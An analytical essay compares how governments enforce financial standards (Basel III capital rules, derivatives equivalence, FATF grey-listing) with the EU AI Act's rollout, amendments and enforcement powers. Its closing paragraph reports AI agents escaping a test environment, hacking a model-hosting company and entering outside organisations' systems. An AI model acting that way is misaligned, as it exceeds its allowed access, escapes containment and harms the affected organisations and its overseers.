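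The EU began applying the lending rules in January 2025, without waiting for the United States. For the trading rules, EU law let the European Commission postpone the start by up to two years if other countries fell behind. The Commission postponed them twice, for the full two years, arguing that European banks should not face the new rules before their international competitors. After American regulators published their March 2026 proposals, people in the EU called for similar relief.

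Canada had started earlier than any of them, in 2023. In the summer of 2024 its regulator delayed further increases in the output floor, citing competitive concerns and the delays in Europe and the United States, according to Investment Executive's *U.K. delays final Basel reforms, again*. In February 2025 it froze the floor at 67.5 percent until further notice. For the company loan in the earlier example, that means $5.4 million of capital instead of $5.8 million. The freeze affects only a small part of the standard, compared with nearly all of it for Britain's delay, but unlike that delay it has no end date.

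The European Commission responded to American delay by postponing its own trading rules rather than putting pressure on the United States. Some European lawmakers suggested penalising American banks if the United States did not adopt the package. Klaas Knot, then chair of the Financial Stability Board, warned that if Basel III fell apart, countries might stop recognising one another's rules as equivalent, and American banks would then lose access to foreign markets. Howard Davies, the first chairman of the FSA, reports this warning in *The Basel consensus is cracking* (2025). Shutting out the big American banks would have been expensive for European companies and governments, which rely on them to sell shares and bonds.

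### Rivals abroad and lobbyists at home

British and Canadian regulators cited foreign competition when they announced the delays, which is good evidence of rivalry. Britain and the EU also delayed the trading rules longest, which fits because banks can move trading between London, Paris and New York much more easily than they can move mortgages. However, Britain's first delays covered mortgages too, so rivalry is not the whole explanation. Ministers wanted growth, and banks had an interest in a later date regardless of what the US did.

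Foreign rivalry explains much less of what American regulators did. The plan changed after an election and a turnover of personnel, and no rival had loosened its rules first. The proposals would give the largest percentage cut, 7.8 percent, to banks with less than $100 billion in assets, few of which compete with foreign banks. Domestic lobbying was also intense. In late 2025 the American Bankers Association and 15 other business groups asked regulators to ease all the main capital rules for large banks, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2025). Nearly all the Republicans on the House Financial Services Committee wrote to regulators with similar concerns about credit and growth.

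Domestic politics in the United States seems to have weakened the standard, and other countries then delayed it too because they feared losing business. An agreement is vulnerable to this when one member's market is so important that the others won't go ahead without it. The importance of the American market also helped to create Basel I.

### Were the requirements too high?

Bowman's main argument concerns competition inside the United States, where she says excessive requirements for low-risk business push it to lenders that regulators supervise less. Bowman (2026) testified to Congress in June that banks' share of new mortgages had fallen from about 60 percent in 2008 to 35 percent in 2023. Money and Banking replies that banks' share of all private lending rose between 2011 and 2016, while capital requirements were rising. It argues that if lending does move somewhere dangerous, regulators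 should extend the rules to the new lenders. Both sets of figures can be right, since mortgages are only part of lending, but Bowman's figures don't show that capital rules caused the fall.

The case for a lower surcharge is stronger where it concerns economic growth. Christopher Waller, a member of the Federal Reserve's board, argued that the formula had become "excessively stringent" because it was not linked to the size of the economy (Federal Reserve, 2026). A bank that only grew in step with the economy moved into a higher surcharge. That is a good reason to index the formula, but not to reduce the weight on short-term borrowing, as the Fed also proposed. Short-term lenders can withdraw their money within days, and the largest banks' use of this funding grew from about 30 percent of risk-weighted assets in 2016 to 40 percent in 2024.

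Foreign competition is a weak argument for the American cuts. The largest American banks have earned higher returns on their shareholders' money than European banks since at least 2015, despite stricter requirements. Lower requirements may also do little to increase lending. According to Money and Banking, the largest American banks bought back a record $33 billion of their own shares in the first quarter of 2026.

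In July 2026, the Bank of England confirmed the lower tier 1 capital benchmark of 13 percent that it had adopted the previous December (*Financial Stability in Focus*, 2026). It justified the cut by citing better measurement of risk, less potential damage from bank failures, and improved procedures for winding up failed banks. Some respondents doubted the last point because governments had stepped outside those procedures in recent bank failures. They also noted that 13 percent was near the low end of academic estimates. The Bank found no evidence that banks were restricting lending to protect their capital, so it expects any gain from lower requirements to come mainly through cheaper borrowing.

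On 26 November 2026 the Bank went further and proposed lowering major banks' tier 1 requirements by about 0.5 percentage points in normal times, according to Morningstar's *Bank of England Proposes Cut to U.K. Bank Capital Requirements* (2026). The Bank left the benchmark at 13 percent. The banks' lobby group, UK Finance, calls the review a key part of the finance minister's reforms, which are meant to support growth and competitiveness as well as stability.

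### What remains of the 2010 agreement

The United States, Britain and the EU have all kept the 7 percent core capital requirement agreed in 2010, the surcharge for the largest banks and the 3 percent leverage minimum. American requirements and the British benchmark, which is equivalent to about 11 percent core capital, remain well above 7 percent. Money and Banking estimates that the March proposals would lower core capital across the American banking system from 13.4 percent of risk-weighted assets to about 12.9 percent. So far, governments have mostly cut what they had added to the Basel minimum, but they have weakened the 2017 limits on banks' internal risk models more.

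The American plan would loosen the 2010 definition of core capital in one place. Banks that collect payments on other lenders' mortgages count the value of that work as an asset, which may be hard to sell in a crisis. Basel III makes them subtract the part above a certain limit from their capital. The Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026) would instead let them subtract nothing and apply a risk weight of 250 percent. For $100 million of such assets above the limit, the core capital needed would fall from $100 million to $17.5 million at a 7 percent requirement.

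Supervision has also become lighter. Barr says the Fed has cut its supervisory staff by more than 30 percent. Adopting the full Basel text would not reverse those cuts.

The plan tightens the definition of capital for banks with assets between $100 billion and $700 billion. They would have to deduct losses on bonds they hold for possible sale, even before selling them, and would have five years to adjust. The largest banks already do this, but Silicon Valley Bank did not have to. The change would not cover bonds a bank says it will keep until they are repaid, and Silicon Valley Bank had classified most of its bonds that way.

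## Derivatives and money laundering: standards enforced through access to markets

The European Union suffered little beyond embarrassment from its failing Basel grade. Governments have enforced two other financial standards by threatening to take business away from places with weak rules, a method the EU now also uses for AI models. For derivatives, American and European regulators made access to their markets depend on the quality of each other's rules. For money laundering, an intergovernmental body publishes lists of countries with weak controls, and most of the punishment comes from banks around the world.

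### AIG's London unit

The most common derivative is the interest rate swap. A company with a variable-rate loan pays a bank a fixed rate and receives the variable one, so its costs stay the same when rates rise. A credit default swap works like insurance on a debt. A bank that has lent $100 million might pay a seller $100,000 a year to cover the loss if the borrower defaults. Before 2008 the seller did not have to keep reserves as an insurer would. Banks and sellers also dealt directly, or "over the counter", so no regulator could add up how much protection one firm had sold.

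American International Group (AIG), then one of the world's largest insurers, sold such protection through a subsidiary with offices in Connecticut and London, whose head worked in London. By the end of 2007 the subsidiary had sold protection on about $527 billion of debt. About $379 billion of that served mainly to reduce the capital that European banks had to hold. Under Basel I, a bank had to hold $8 million of capital against a $100 million company loan. If it bought protection from a French-licensed bank that AIG owned, it had to hold only $1.6 million, because the rules then treated the loan as a claim on a bank.

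The losses came from a smaller group of contracts, on securities backed partly by subprime mortgages. AIG had promised to hand over cash if those securities fell in value or if its own credit rating fell. Rating agencies downgraded AIG on 15 September 2008, and the next day the Federal Reserve agreed to lend it up to $85 billion. Government support eventually reached about $182 billion. The government later recovered its money, but in 2008 American taxpayers bore the risk of contracts that traders had arranged largely in London.

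American politicians blamed London for this, which was only partly fair. In 2000 Congress had exempted most derivatives between large firms from regulation, so AIG could have sold the same contracts from Connecticut. AIG's group supervisor was the federal agency for savings associations, because AIG owned a small savings bank. In 2007 French regulators accepted that agency's oversight as equivalent to European supervision. Equivalence had therefore already failed in this case before anyone proposed using it to raise standards.

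### What the G20 agreed

The G20 leaders agreed in 2009 that dealers should report every over-the-counter derivatives contract to a central database, called a trade repository. Standardised contracts were to trade on exchanges or electronic platforms where appropriate, and to go through clearing houses by the end of 2012. Contracts that did not go through clearing houses would need more capital. According to the Financial Stability Board's *G20 Implementation Monitoring Review* (2025), in 2011 the leaders added minimum standards for the margin, or security deposit, that the two sides of an uncleared contract must exchange.

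A clearing house becomes the buyer to every seller and the seller to every buyer. It collects margin from both sides at the start of a trade and more each day from whichever side is losing. It also offsets debts. If A owes B 100, B owes C 100 and C owes A 90, then A pays the clearing house 10, C receives 10 and B drops out. If these rules had applied to AIG, it would have had to post margin from the first day, which would have made selling so much protection very expensive. Its contracts were probably too customized for a clearing house, so the margin rule for uncleared trades would have mattered more.

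Clearing and margin requirements cost dealers money, so a country that delayed them could hope to attract dealers. The AIG case had shown that the harm might fall on another country. This corresponds to the case in the two-country example where half the harm falls abroad. Congress responded by applying American rules abroad.

### American rules in London

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 applied US derivatives rules to business abroad that had a direct and significant connection with the United States. Under it, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the main US derivatives regulator, claimed authority over some foreign banks and over the foreign units of American ones. Its chairman, Gary Gensler, repeatedly cited AIG in defending this claim. The EU was writing its own law, and a trade between a New York bank and a Paris bank could fall under both sets of rules, which might require different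 clearing houses for a contract that can be cleared only once. *A Long Way to Go*, in the trade publication WatersTechnology, called the reach of the US law the "most extraordinary example" of the disputes over foreign rules.

On 11 July 2013 the American regulator and the European Commission announced an understanding that each would rely on the other's rules where they achieved similar results, an arrangement the Americans call substituted compliance. In December the American regulator accepted some of the rules of the EU and five other jurisdictions. The two sides disputed the details for years, but neither had to drop its main requirements to reach agreement.

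Banks still found a way around them. The American guidance covered a foreign subsidiary if its American parent guaranteed its debts. Several large banks removed the guarantees from their contracts, so trades between their London units and other foreign firms escaped the American rules. As with the conduits under Basel I, the banks changed little beyond the legal form of the business.

Evangelos Benos, Richard Payne and Michalis Vasios, in a study for the Bank of England, measured a similar response to the American requirement to trade swaps on electronic platforms. Trading conditions for the affected contracts improved by between 12 and 19 percent compared with similar contracts outside the rule, because dealers had to compete harder. But dealers moved much of the euro swap trading they did with each other from the United States to Europe, apparently to protect their profits. London's deep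 market in euro swaps made this possible, but dealers could not give up American customers who wanted dollar swaps.

### The 2016 decision on clearing houses

The roles were reversed in the next dispute, when the EU had to decide whether American clearing houses met European standards. If it refused to recognise them, European banks would need far more capital to do business with them. Under the Basel rules, a $100 million exposure to a recognised clearing house has a risk weight of 2 percent and needs $160,000 of capital. Without recognition, the weight would typically be 20 percent or more, requiring at least $1.6 million. For more than three years the EU threatened to impose the higher requirement but kept postponing it, because its own banks would have borne much of the cost.

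The two sides disagreed mainly about margin on futures, which are standardised derivatives traded on exchanges. European rules made clearing houses collect enough to cover two days of price movements, but let them offset one client's position against another's. American rules covered one day and allowed no such offset. Suppose one client of a broker bets 100 on a price rise, another bets 60 on a fall, and covering one day's movement takes margin of 10 percent. Under the American rules, the clearing house collects 10 + 6 = 16. A typical two-day movement is about 1.4 times as large as a one-day movement, so under the European rules it collects about 14 percent of the difference of 40, or 5.6. If both clients bet on a rise, it still collects 16 under the American rules, but 22.4 under the European ones.

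Neither rule was stricter in every respect, so a line-by-line comparison would have found neither equivalent to the other. In March 2016 the European Commission accepted American clearing houses on conditions. Those that wanted European business had to collect enough margin to cover two days on their member firms' own positions, adopt safeguards against sudden increases in margin, and hold enough money to survive the failure of their two largest members. The EU left the American method in place for clients' positions and soon let its own clearing houses use it too. Each side got its approach accepted where it worked well.

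Equivalence decisions do not always depend on safety. In 2019 the EU let its recognition of Swiss stock exchanges lapse during a dispute with Switzerland over a general treaty, although nobody had accused the exchanges of lowering their standards. Switzerland responded by barring EU exchanges from trading Swiss companies' shares, and that trading moved to Zurich. The EU has been much more careful with London's clearing houses, which clear most euro interest rate swaps. It has extended their recognition several times since Brexit, most recently until June 2028, because its own banks depend on them.

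### How far clearing has spread

Governments missed the 2012 deadline by years. In 2015 only China, India, Japan, South Korea and the United States required central clearing for any type of swap, according to FIA (2015), the futures industry's trade association. By 2022, 17 of the Financial Stability Board's 24 member jurisdictions required it and 13 required trading on platforms, according to the board's *OTC derivatives market reforms* (2022). Half of the increase in clearing requirements since 2015 came from one EU law, which applied to six of the board's members at once, including Britain, then still in the EU.

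Progress has since nearly stopped. The 2025 review found that only one jurisdiction had adopted clearing or platform rules in five years. The Financial Stability Board's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records no change on derivatives between September 2024 and January 2026. But the 2025 review calls the reforms "largely complete", because the countries without the rules account for a small share of trading. According to Bank for International Settlements statistics, clearing houses handle roughly three-quarters of interest rate derivatives by amount outstanding, and somewhat less of credit default swaps. They handle only a few percent of currency contracts, most of which the rules do not cover.

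The margin rules for uncleared contracts took full effect in September 2022. Regulators reviewed them in December 2025 and found no material problems, according to the news site Mondo Visione. The databases have been less useful because legal barriers still stop regulators from sharing much of the data across borders. An official looking for the next AIG might therefore see only part of its contracts.

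The derivatives reforms spread partly because banks needed access to foreign markets. WatersTechnology's *FSB Sees Some Progress in OTC Reform* reported that some governments waited for the American, European and Japanese rules before writing their own, as they would if they expected their banks to need those markets. But large banks were already clearing interest rate swaps with one another in London years before any law required it, because cancelling out debts reduces the capital they need. Mondo Visione's *FSB reports on reforms to OTC derivatives markets* (2017) notes that by 2017 clearing had increased much more for interest rate contracts than for credit default swaps. The standard therefore spread furthest where following it was also profitable.

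### Inspections and lists

Money laundering means disguising the proceeds of crime as honest income. Lax banking centres earn fees from it, and most of the victims live elsewhere, so a country acting alone has little reason to be strict. In 1989 the G7 countries created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) to write common rules, such as requiring banks to identify their customers and report suspicious payments. Almost every country has now accepted these standards, either as an FATF member or through a regional body.

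FATF checks countries' compliance with its standards through peer reviews called mutual evaluations. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026) describes the process. FATF's staff agree a timetable with the country at least six months before a visit, and the country submits its laws and evidence that they work. About five experts from other countries, including a lawyer, a financial specialist and someone from law enforcement, visit for about ten working days. At least 27 weeks after the visit, all the members discuss the draft report at a plenary meeting, which decides its final content. The report grades both the country's laws and their effectiveness. A country with poor enough results, such as the lowest grade on six of the 11 effectiveness goals, goes into a further review that can lead to FATF listing it.

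FATF published its first list in June 2000, naming 15 "non-cooperative" jurisdictions, among them the Bahamas, the Cayman Islands, Liechtenstein, Panama, Israel, Russia and the Philippines. It judged them against 25 criteria it had already published, and it threatened countries that did not reform with countermeasures such as extra checks on their transactions. The Bahamas, the Cayman Islands, Liechtenstein and Panama changed their laws and left the list within a year. FATF listed 23 jurisdictions altogether and had removed them all by October 2006. Many of them resented being listed, since none was a FATF member at the time and they had not helped to write the criteria.

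The present system, which followed the 2008 crisis, has two lists that FATF updates every February, June and October. The grey list covers countries that have promised to fix their weaknesses by agreed dates. In June 2026 it had 22 countries, according to FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026). On 30 October FATF removed Bulgaria, Ivory Coast, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco, which left 18. The black list contains Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. FATF asks governments to take countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, and asks banks to make extra checks on business with Myanmar, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026).

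### What listing costs a country

Grey-listing hurts a country through the reactions of foreign banks, though FATF doesn't ask anyone to stop dealing with listed countries. To send or receive dollars, a bank in a small country usually needs an account with a large international bank, known as a correspondent. Correspondents rely on automated systems that rate countries by risk, and many update the ratings when FATF publishes its list. A worse rating leads to extra checks, which can make a small bank's account unprofitable for the correspondent to keep.

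*The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), a working paper from the International Monetary Fund, estimated how grey-listing affects the money flowing into a country, using quarterly data on 89 mostly emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017. Because inflows also depend on many other things, such as American interest rates, growth and the exchange rate, the researchers used a statistical method called the lasso, which starts with a long list of possible influences and keeps those that help the prediction, so that researchers do not choose them by hand. They found that grey-listing reduced inflows by 7.6 percent of GDP on average, which would be $1.9 billion less in a quarter for a country that produces $25 billion a quarter.

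There are reasons to doubt that the effect is this large. Kida and Paetzold's separate estimates for direct investment, shares and bonds, and other flows add up to 9.5 percent, well above their estimate for the total. They had usable data for only about 40 listed countries. Lagarda and Verastegui, working for the Inter-American Development Bank, used a similar method on 86 countries, 45 of them listed at some point, and found a drop of between 1.3 and 2.6 percent of quarterly GDP, or $325 million to $650 million in the same example. To separate the effect of the listing from that of the bad news before it, they also looked for a sudden break in the quarter when FATF published its decision, and found one of between 1.2 and 1.4 percentage points. The drop was concentrated in emerging and developing countries and in those most open to trade and foreign capital.

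Earlier studies found weaker effects. The political scientist Robert Kudrle found little systematic effect on bank flows in 38 tax havens between 2000 and 2007, a period that the old list covers. Balakina and colleagues compared 126 countries over 15 years and found no consistent effect on total bank flows, although money left listed countries faster. Collin and colleagues counted payment messages between banks and found that listed countries received 7 to 10 percent fewer payments, with no consistent change in the number they sent. Some of these differences come from the data, because annual figures hide a fall that lasts two or three quarters, and investors who expect a listing may leave before it happens. The evidence supports a real effect, mainly on incoming money, that is probably nearer to Lagarda and Verastegui's estimate than to the 7.6 percent.

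### Laws without enforcement

A country can pass laws to satisfy inspectors and then not enforce them. FATF listed the Philippines in 2000, and the country passed its first money-laundering law in September 2001, days before FATF's deadline for countermeasures. FATF found the law too weak, the Philippines amended it in 2003, and FATF took the country off the list in 2005. The Philippines was on the grey list again from 2021 to 2025. Azinge-Egbiri and colleagues, as summarised by Lagarda and Verastegui, argue that listing can trap developing countries in cycles of superficial compliance while damaging their economies.

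FATF's own results show the same gap. In 2022 it reported that 76 percent of countries had satisfactory laws, up from 36 percent ten years earlier, but that many still used them poorly. To test practice directly, the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as consultants and emailed about 3,700 company-formation firms in more than 180 countries, asking them to set up anonymous companies. Almost half of the replies did not ask for proper proof of identity. Firms in tax havens such as the Cayman Islands, which had been under pressure for years, followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States. So listing changed behaviour in some of the places it targeted. It is much harder to tell whether total money laundering fell, and Lagarda and Verastegui say their results concern lending and payments, not crime.

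FATF has tried to close the gap by visiting a country before removing it from its list. These visits are meant to confirm that the reforms are working and will last, according to a notice from the consultancy Rosemont International, *FATF update on the list of monitored jurisdictions* (2026). The round of evaluations that began in late 2025 also puts more weight on results. That should make good grades harder to earn with new laws alone, but effectiveness is harder to measure than the content of a law, so assessments are more open to dispute.

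### Why exclusion worked, and on whom

Threatening to exclude a country from a market works only if the country needs that market. Nearly every country needs dollar payments, so banks in Panama or the Philippines care about a list that has no legal force. The threat has little effect on countries with little access left to lose. Iran and North Korea, which sanctions had already cut off from most international banking, have been on the black list for over a decade. The threat is also weak when exclusion would hurt the side imposing it, as the EU showed when it repeatedly extended access for American and British clearing houses.

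A jurisdiction under pressure must also know what to change. FATF publishes its standards, its evaluation reports and a list of remaining tasks for each grey-listed country, so a small state can plan its legislation around them. The Swiss stock exchanges had no such list, because the dispute was about a treaty and no improvement in their rules would have settled it. A published test also makes it harder to use limits on market access as a disguised trade barrier, though it encourages countries to satisfy the test's wording rather than its purpose.

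Finally, reform has to bring the lost business back. FATF removed South Africa, Nigeria, Mozambique and Burkina Faso in October 2025, and Algeria and Namibia in June 2026, according to *Jurisdictions under increased monitoring* (2026), from New Zealand's Department of Internal Affairs. Other listed countries can see from these removals that reform is worthwhile. But Lagarda and Verastegui estimate that only 40 to 70 percent of the lost inflows return, probably because correspondent banks are slower to reopen accounts than to close them. A government that expects to recover only half of what it lost has less reason to reform quickly. Vietnam remains on the list, and FATF put it on notice in October for slow reform, according to *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'* (Ghosh and Strohecker, 2026).

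Much of the grey list's force depends on banks' own caution, and Britain has just removed some of the law behind the list. Since 30 June 2026, a FATF listing has required British firms to make extra checks only if the country is on the black list, according to HM Treasury's *Money Laundering Advisory Notice* (2026). Firms must still make these checks when they judge a customer to be high-risk for other reasons. If inflows to grey-listed countries now fall less than before, the legal requirement mattered more than the studies assume.

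The country that controls the market is the hardest to discipline. Correspondent banks cannot enforce FATF's standards on the United States by cutting off New York. In 2016 FATF gave the United States its lowest grade for tracking who really owns companies, but it never put the country on its grey list. A 2021 law required companies to report their owners to the Treasury, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted all American companies.

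## The EU AI Act: strict rules from a large market

The European Union regulates artificial intelligence much as it regulated derivatives, by requiring companies to follow its rules to get access to its market. Its AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and covers foreign companies as well as European ones. Companies and the American government have pressed the EU to loosen the act, and in July 2026 the EU postponed one large part by a year or more but kept the part that applies to frontier developers.

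### Who must comply, and with what

The Act applies to anyone who offers AI on the EU market and to foreign companies whose AI produces results that people there use, as the law firm Cooley explains. A Californian company that ranks job applicants for a French employer must therefore comply, even if it runs the AI on servers in Texas and sends only the ranking to Paris. Before 2008, foreign banks could lend in London through branches that followed their home countries' capital rules. The AI Act does not let foreign companies follow their home countries' rules instead, so they can avoid it only by not serving people in the EU.

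One part of the Act covers high-risk uses, including hiring, education, credit, policing, critical infrastructure and AI that protects the safety of a regulated product, such as a medical device. The supplier of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check its training data, keep records and make human oversight possible. Before selling the system, the supplier must also show that it meets these requirements.

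The other part covers general-purpose models, whatever people use them for. Developers must document each model, publish a summary of its training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Ten thousand chips that each perform 500 trillion operations a second would reach that total in about 23 days. The developer of such a model must test it for severe risks, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

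These duties take up only a few paragraphs of the Act, so the European Commission asked independent experts to write a code of practice, which they finished in July 2025. A developer that follows the code's safety chapter writes a safety framework and sends a report on each new model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the model rules. The framework must cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of human control and large-scale manipulation. According to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026), Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the code. Signing is voluntary, but companies that didn't sign must still obey the Act and can expect more questions from the AI Office.

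### Threats, lobbying and tariffs

In the best-known threat to leave the EU over the planned Act, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters in London in May 2023 that the company would try to comply but would "cease operating" in the EU if it could not. Two days later he wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave, and that September the company announced an office in Dublin. Documents obtained by *Time* magazine show that in 2022 OpenAI had quietly asked EU officials not to treat general-purpose systems as high-risk in themselves. The final Act does not treat them that way, but other companies wanted the same thing, so the documents do not prove that OpenAI was responsible.

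France and Germany had more influence because the Act needed the support of national governments. In November 2023 they and Italy proposed replacing binding rules for models with codes of conduct that initially carried no penalties. France wanted to protect Mistral AI, a start-up founded that year, and Germany had its own developer, Aleph Alpha. In December the governments accepted a compromise that kept binding rules but reserved the strictest for models above the 10^25 threshold, which almost certainly excluded every European model at the time. President Emmanuel Macron still complained that Europe would "regulate things that we will no longer produce or invent".

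This was defensive competition in Ringe's sense, except that the two governments feared Mistral and Aleph Alpha would lose to American rivals and did not expect them to move abroad. The Act would also raise many of those rivals' costs.

Competitiveness became the EU's main economic theme after September 2024, when Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, published a report on Europe's slow growth. In February 2025 the Commission abandoned a proposed law that would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to win compensation. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, denied that American pressure was the reason. Ringe would let governments compete over rules only if firms bear the losses they cause, and the abandoned law was one way to make AI companies do so.

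The United States then pressed the EU to loosen its rules, partly by using access to its own market. In April 2025 its mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to oppose the draft code of practice. In August President Donald Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. In November his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked lower steel and aluminium tariffs to looser EU digital rules. The EU sells the United States more than €500 billion of goods a year, so such threats are expensive to ignore. Governments used market access to raise foreign standards in derivatives, but they can also use it to lower them.

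Meta refused to sign the code in July 2025. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" and that the code went beyond the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, which suggests that safety was not every company's main objection. Also in July, executives of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the Act. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, replied that there would be no pause. In September Draghi called for a pause in the high-risk rules, and in November the Commission proposed one.

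### Products that arrived late

Companies have withheld products from the EU more often than they have threatened to leave it.

| Product | First release | EU release | Main legal obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | Data protection |
| Meta's AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025 | Data protection |
| Apple's AI features on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | Competition law for large platforms |
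| OpenAI's Sora video generator | December 2024 | February 2025 | OpenAI named none |

The AI Act's duties for models began only in August 2025, so they did not apply to any of these releases. Companies may have held products back partly to influence how officials would write and apply the Act, but they cited laws that were older or concerned other subjects. American export limits on models, which are separate from EU law, can also keep a product out of Europe.

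Three of the four products arrived within five months. Meta has gone further with its downloadable models. In 2024, citing unpredictable regulation, it withheld image-processing versions from the EU. Its licence for Llama 4, released in April 2025, gives no rights to people or companies based there, although Europeans may use products that others build with it. Meta earns its European income from advertising, so it loses little by withholding a free model. OpenAI and Anthropic sell their models directly and would lose revenue by withholding them. That potential loss probably explains why the developers most affected by the Act have mostly stayed in the EU despite their complaints.

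### What the 2026 amendments changed

The Commission proposed the amendments on 19 November 2025. Parliament set out its own changes in March 2026 and approved the final text on 16 June, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The new law took effect on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have begun. The table lists the dates from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

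| | Original date | Date after the amendments |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring, credit and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-made content, for generators already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or images of child sexual abuse | none | 2 December 2026 |
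| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | unchanged |
| The AI Office's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | unchanged |

The delay will have lasting effects because the high-risk duties do not apply to systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless the supplier significantly changes the design. A hiring system that first goes on sale in November 2027 can therefore remain exempt until its design changes significantly. Under the original timetable, it would have had to comply from its first sale. Suppliers update most software often, so many will lose the exemption. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

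Lawmakers also loosened some duties permanently. They took AI in machinery out of most of the Act and told the Commission to write comparable requirements into the separate machinery law by August 2028. They also narrowed the definition of a safety component. Companies no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI well enough, but they must still take measures to support that understanding. Lawmakers rejected some of the Commission's proposed cuts, however. For example, suppliers that decide their own system is not high-risk must still register it in a public database, a requirement the Commission had wanted to drop.

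The Commission's proposal did not include the ban on sexual images. Lawmakers added it after users of Grok, xAI's chatbot, produced large numbers of such images of real women around the start of 2026. The ban covers systems designed to produce these images and systems whose suppliers have not taken reasonable measures to prevent them. The scandal led to a stricter rule while the rest of the law was being loosened, much as bank failures had led to stricter capital rules.

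### Rivalry or unfinished standards

In the preamble to the new law, lawmakers justified the delay by saying that the technical standards telling companies how to comply were late, as were the national authorities that would check compliance. There is good evidence that both were late. The European standards bodies missed their 2025 deadline. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that by March 2026 only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which authority would be their contact point, seven months after the deadline for doing so. Another law firm's summary, Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), also counts the missing standards among the causes.

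This explanation also predicts which rules the EU delayed. The rules for AI models had a finished code of practice by July 2025 and took effect on time in August. The high-risk rules, which had no finished standards, were delayed.

If the EU had been trying to stop companies from leaving, it should have delayed the rules for frontier developers rather than those for employers and banks. An employer in Lyon or a bank in Madrid can't escape the Act by buying software from abroad, because the Act covers any AI output used in the EU. Frontier developers can withhold new models from the EU, and the American government was lobbying for them, yet they got no delay. The EU had similarly departed from Basel III when it lowered the capital required for loans to small companies, which are also unlikely to move.

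Fear of losing companies is only one form of regulatory competition. Officials may also loosen a rule because they expect their own industries to fall behind, and there is plenty of evidence that EU officials did so. The Slovenian communications regulator AKOS describes the simplification package as a way to make the EU more competitive in technology. The *New York Times* reported in September 2026, after more than 20 interviews, that fears about competitiveness had slowed the Act (summarized in Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). Draghi called for a pause two months before the Commission's proposal, which makes his call better evidence than politicians' later statements.

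Late standards also cannot explain the whole package. The original Act let the Commission write its own specifications if the standards bodies were late, and it had not done so. The Commission first proposed that the duties start when the standards were ready, and no later than December 2027 for uses such as hiring. Lawmakers made December 2027 the fixed start date for those uses to give companies certainty, so the duties will wait until then even if the standards are finished sooner. Late standards also do not explain why the package relaxed the duty to train staff.

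The unfinished standards therefore explain why the EU needed some delay, but concern about competitiveness better explains why the delay was long and came with permanent cuts. The concessions went largely to European manufacturers and to companies that use AI, which had lobbied at home. The remaining rules apply mainly to American developers.

Rivalry may matter more for rules the EU has not yet written. The *New York Times* also reported that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and her colleagues had not decided whether to regulate AI more strictly, because doing so could harm the EU economically and geopolitically if other countries did not follow. British regulators had a similar worry before 2007, when they would not go beyond the Basel minimum.

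### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August the AI Office has been able to demand documents from developers and examine their models, including the source code. It can also require a developer to reduce a risk or, in extreme cases, to withdraw a model. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph calculates that the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, would exceed €9 billion.

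A developer with worldwide sales of €20 billion, including €4 billion in the EU, could be fined at most €600 million for breaking the model rules. Leaving the EU would cost it more in lost sales each year than a single maximum fine. An order to withdraw its models would be a stronger threat, since it would put the whole €4 billion at risk. But it would also be harder to use, because European companies that had built products on those models would lose them too. The EU faced the same difficulty when it threatened to stop recognising American clearing houses.

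The powers don't yet cover every model. Developers generally have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. This gap matters less each month as newer models replace the older ones. The 2026 amendments also put the AI Office in charge of products that developers build on their own models, such as chatbots. For these products, it can inspect a company's offices in the EU and charge the company up to 5 percent of its average daily turnover for each day it fails to cooperate. For the developer with €20 billion in annual turnover, that is about €2.7 million a day.

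The AI Office prefers to start with informal talks and to use its powers only if these fail, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk.

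In July an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model had gained access to three outside organisations during testing. In September Google disclosed that its Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). That month Regnier, who in 2025 had ruled out a pause, said that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the Commission had not publicly raised a recall over specific incidents before.

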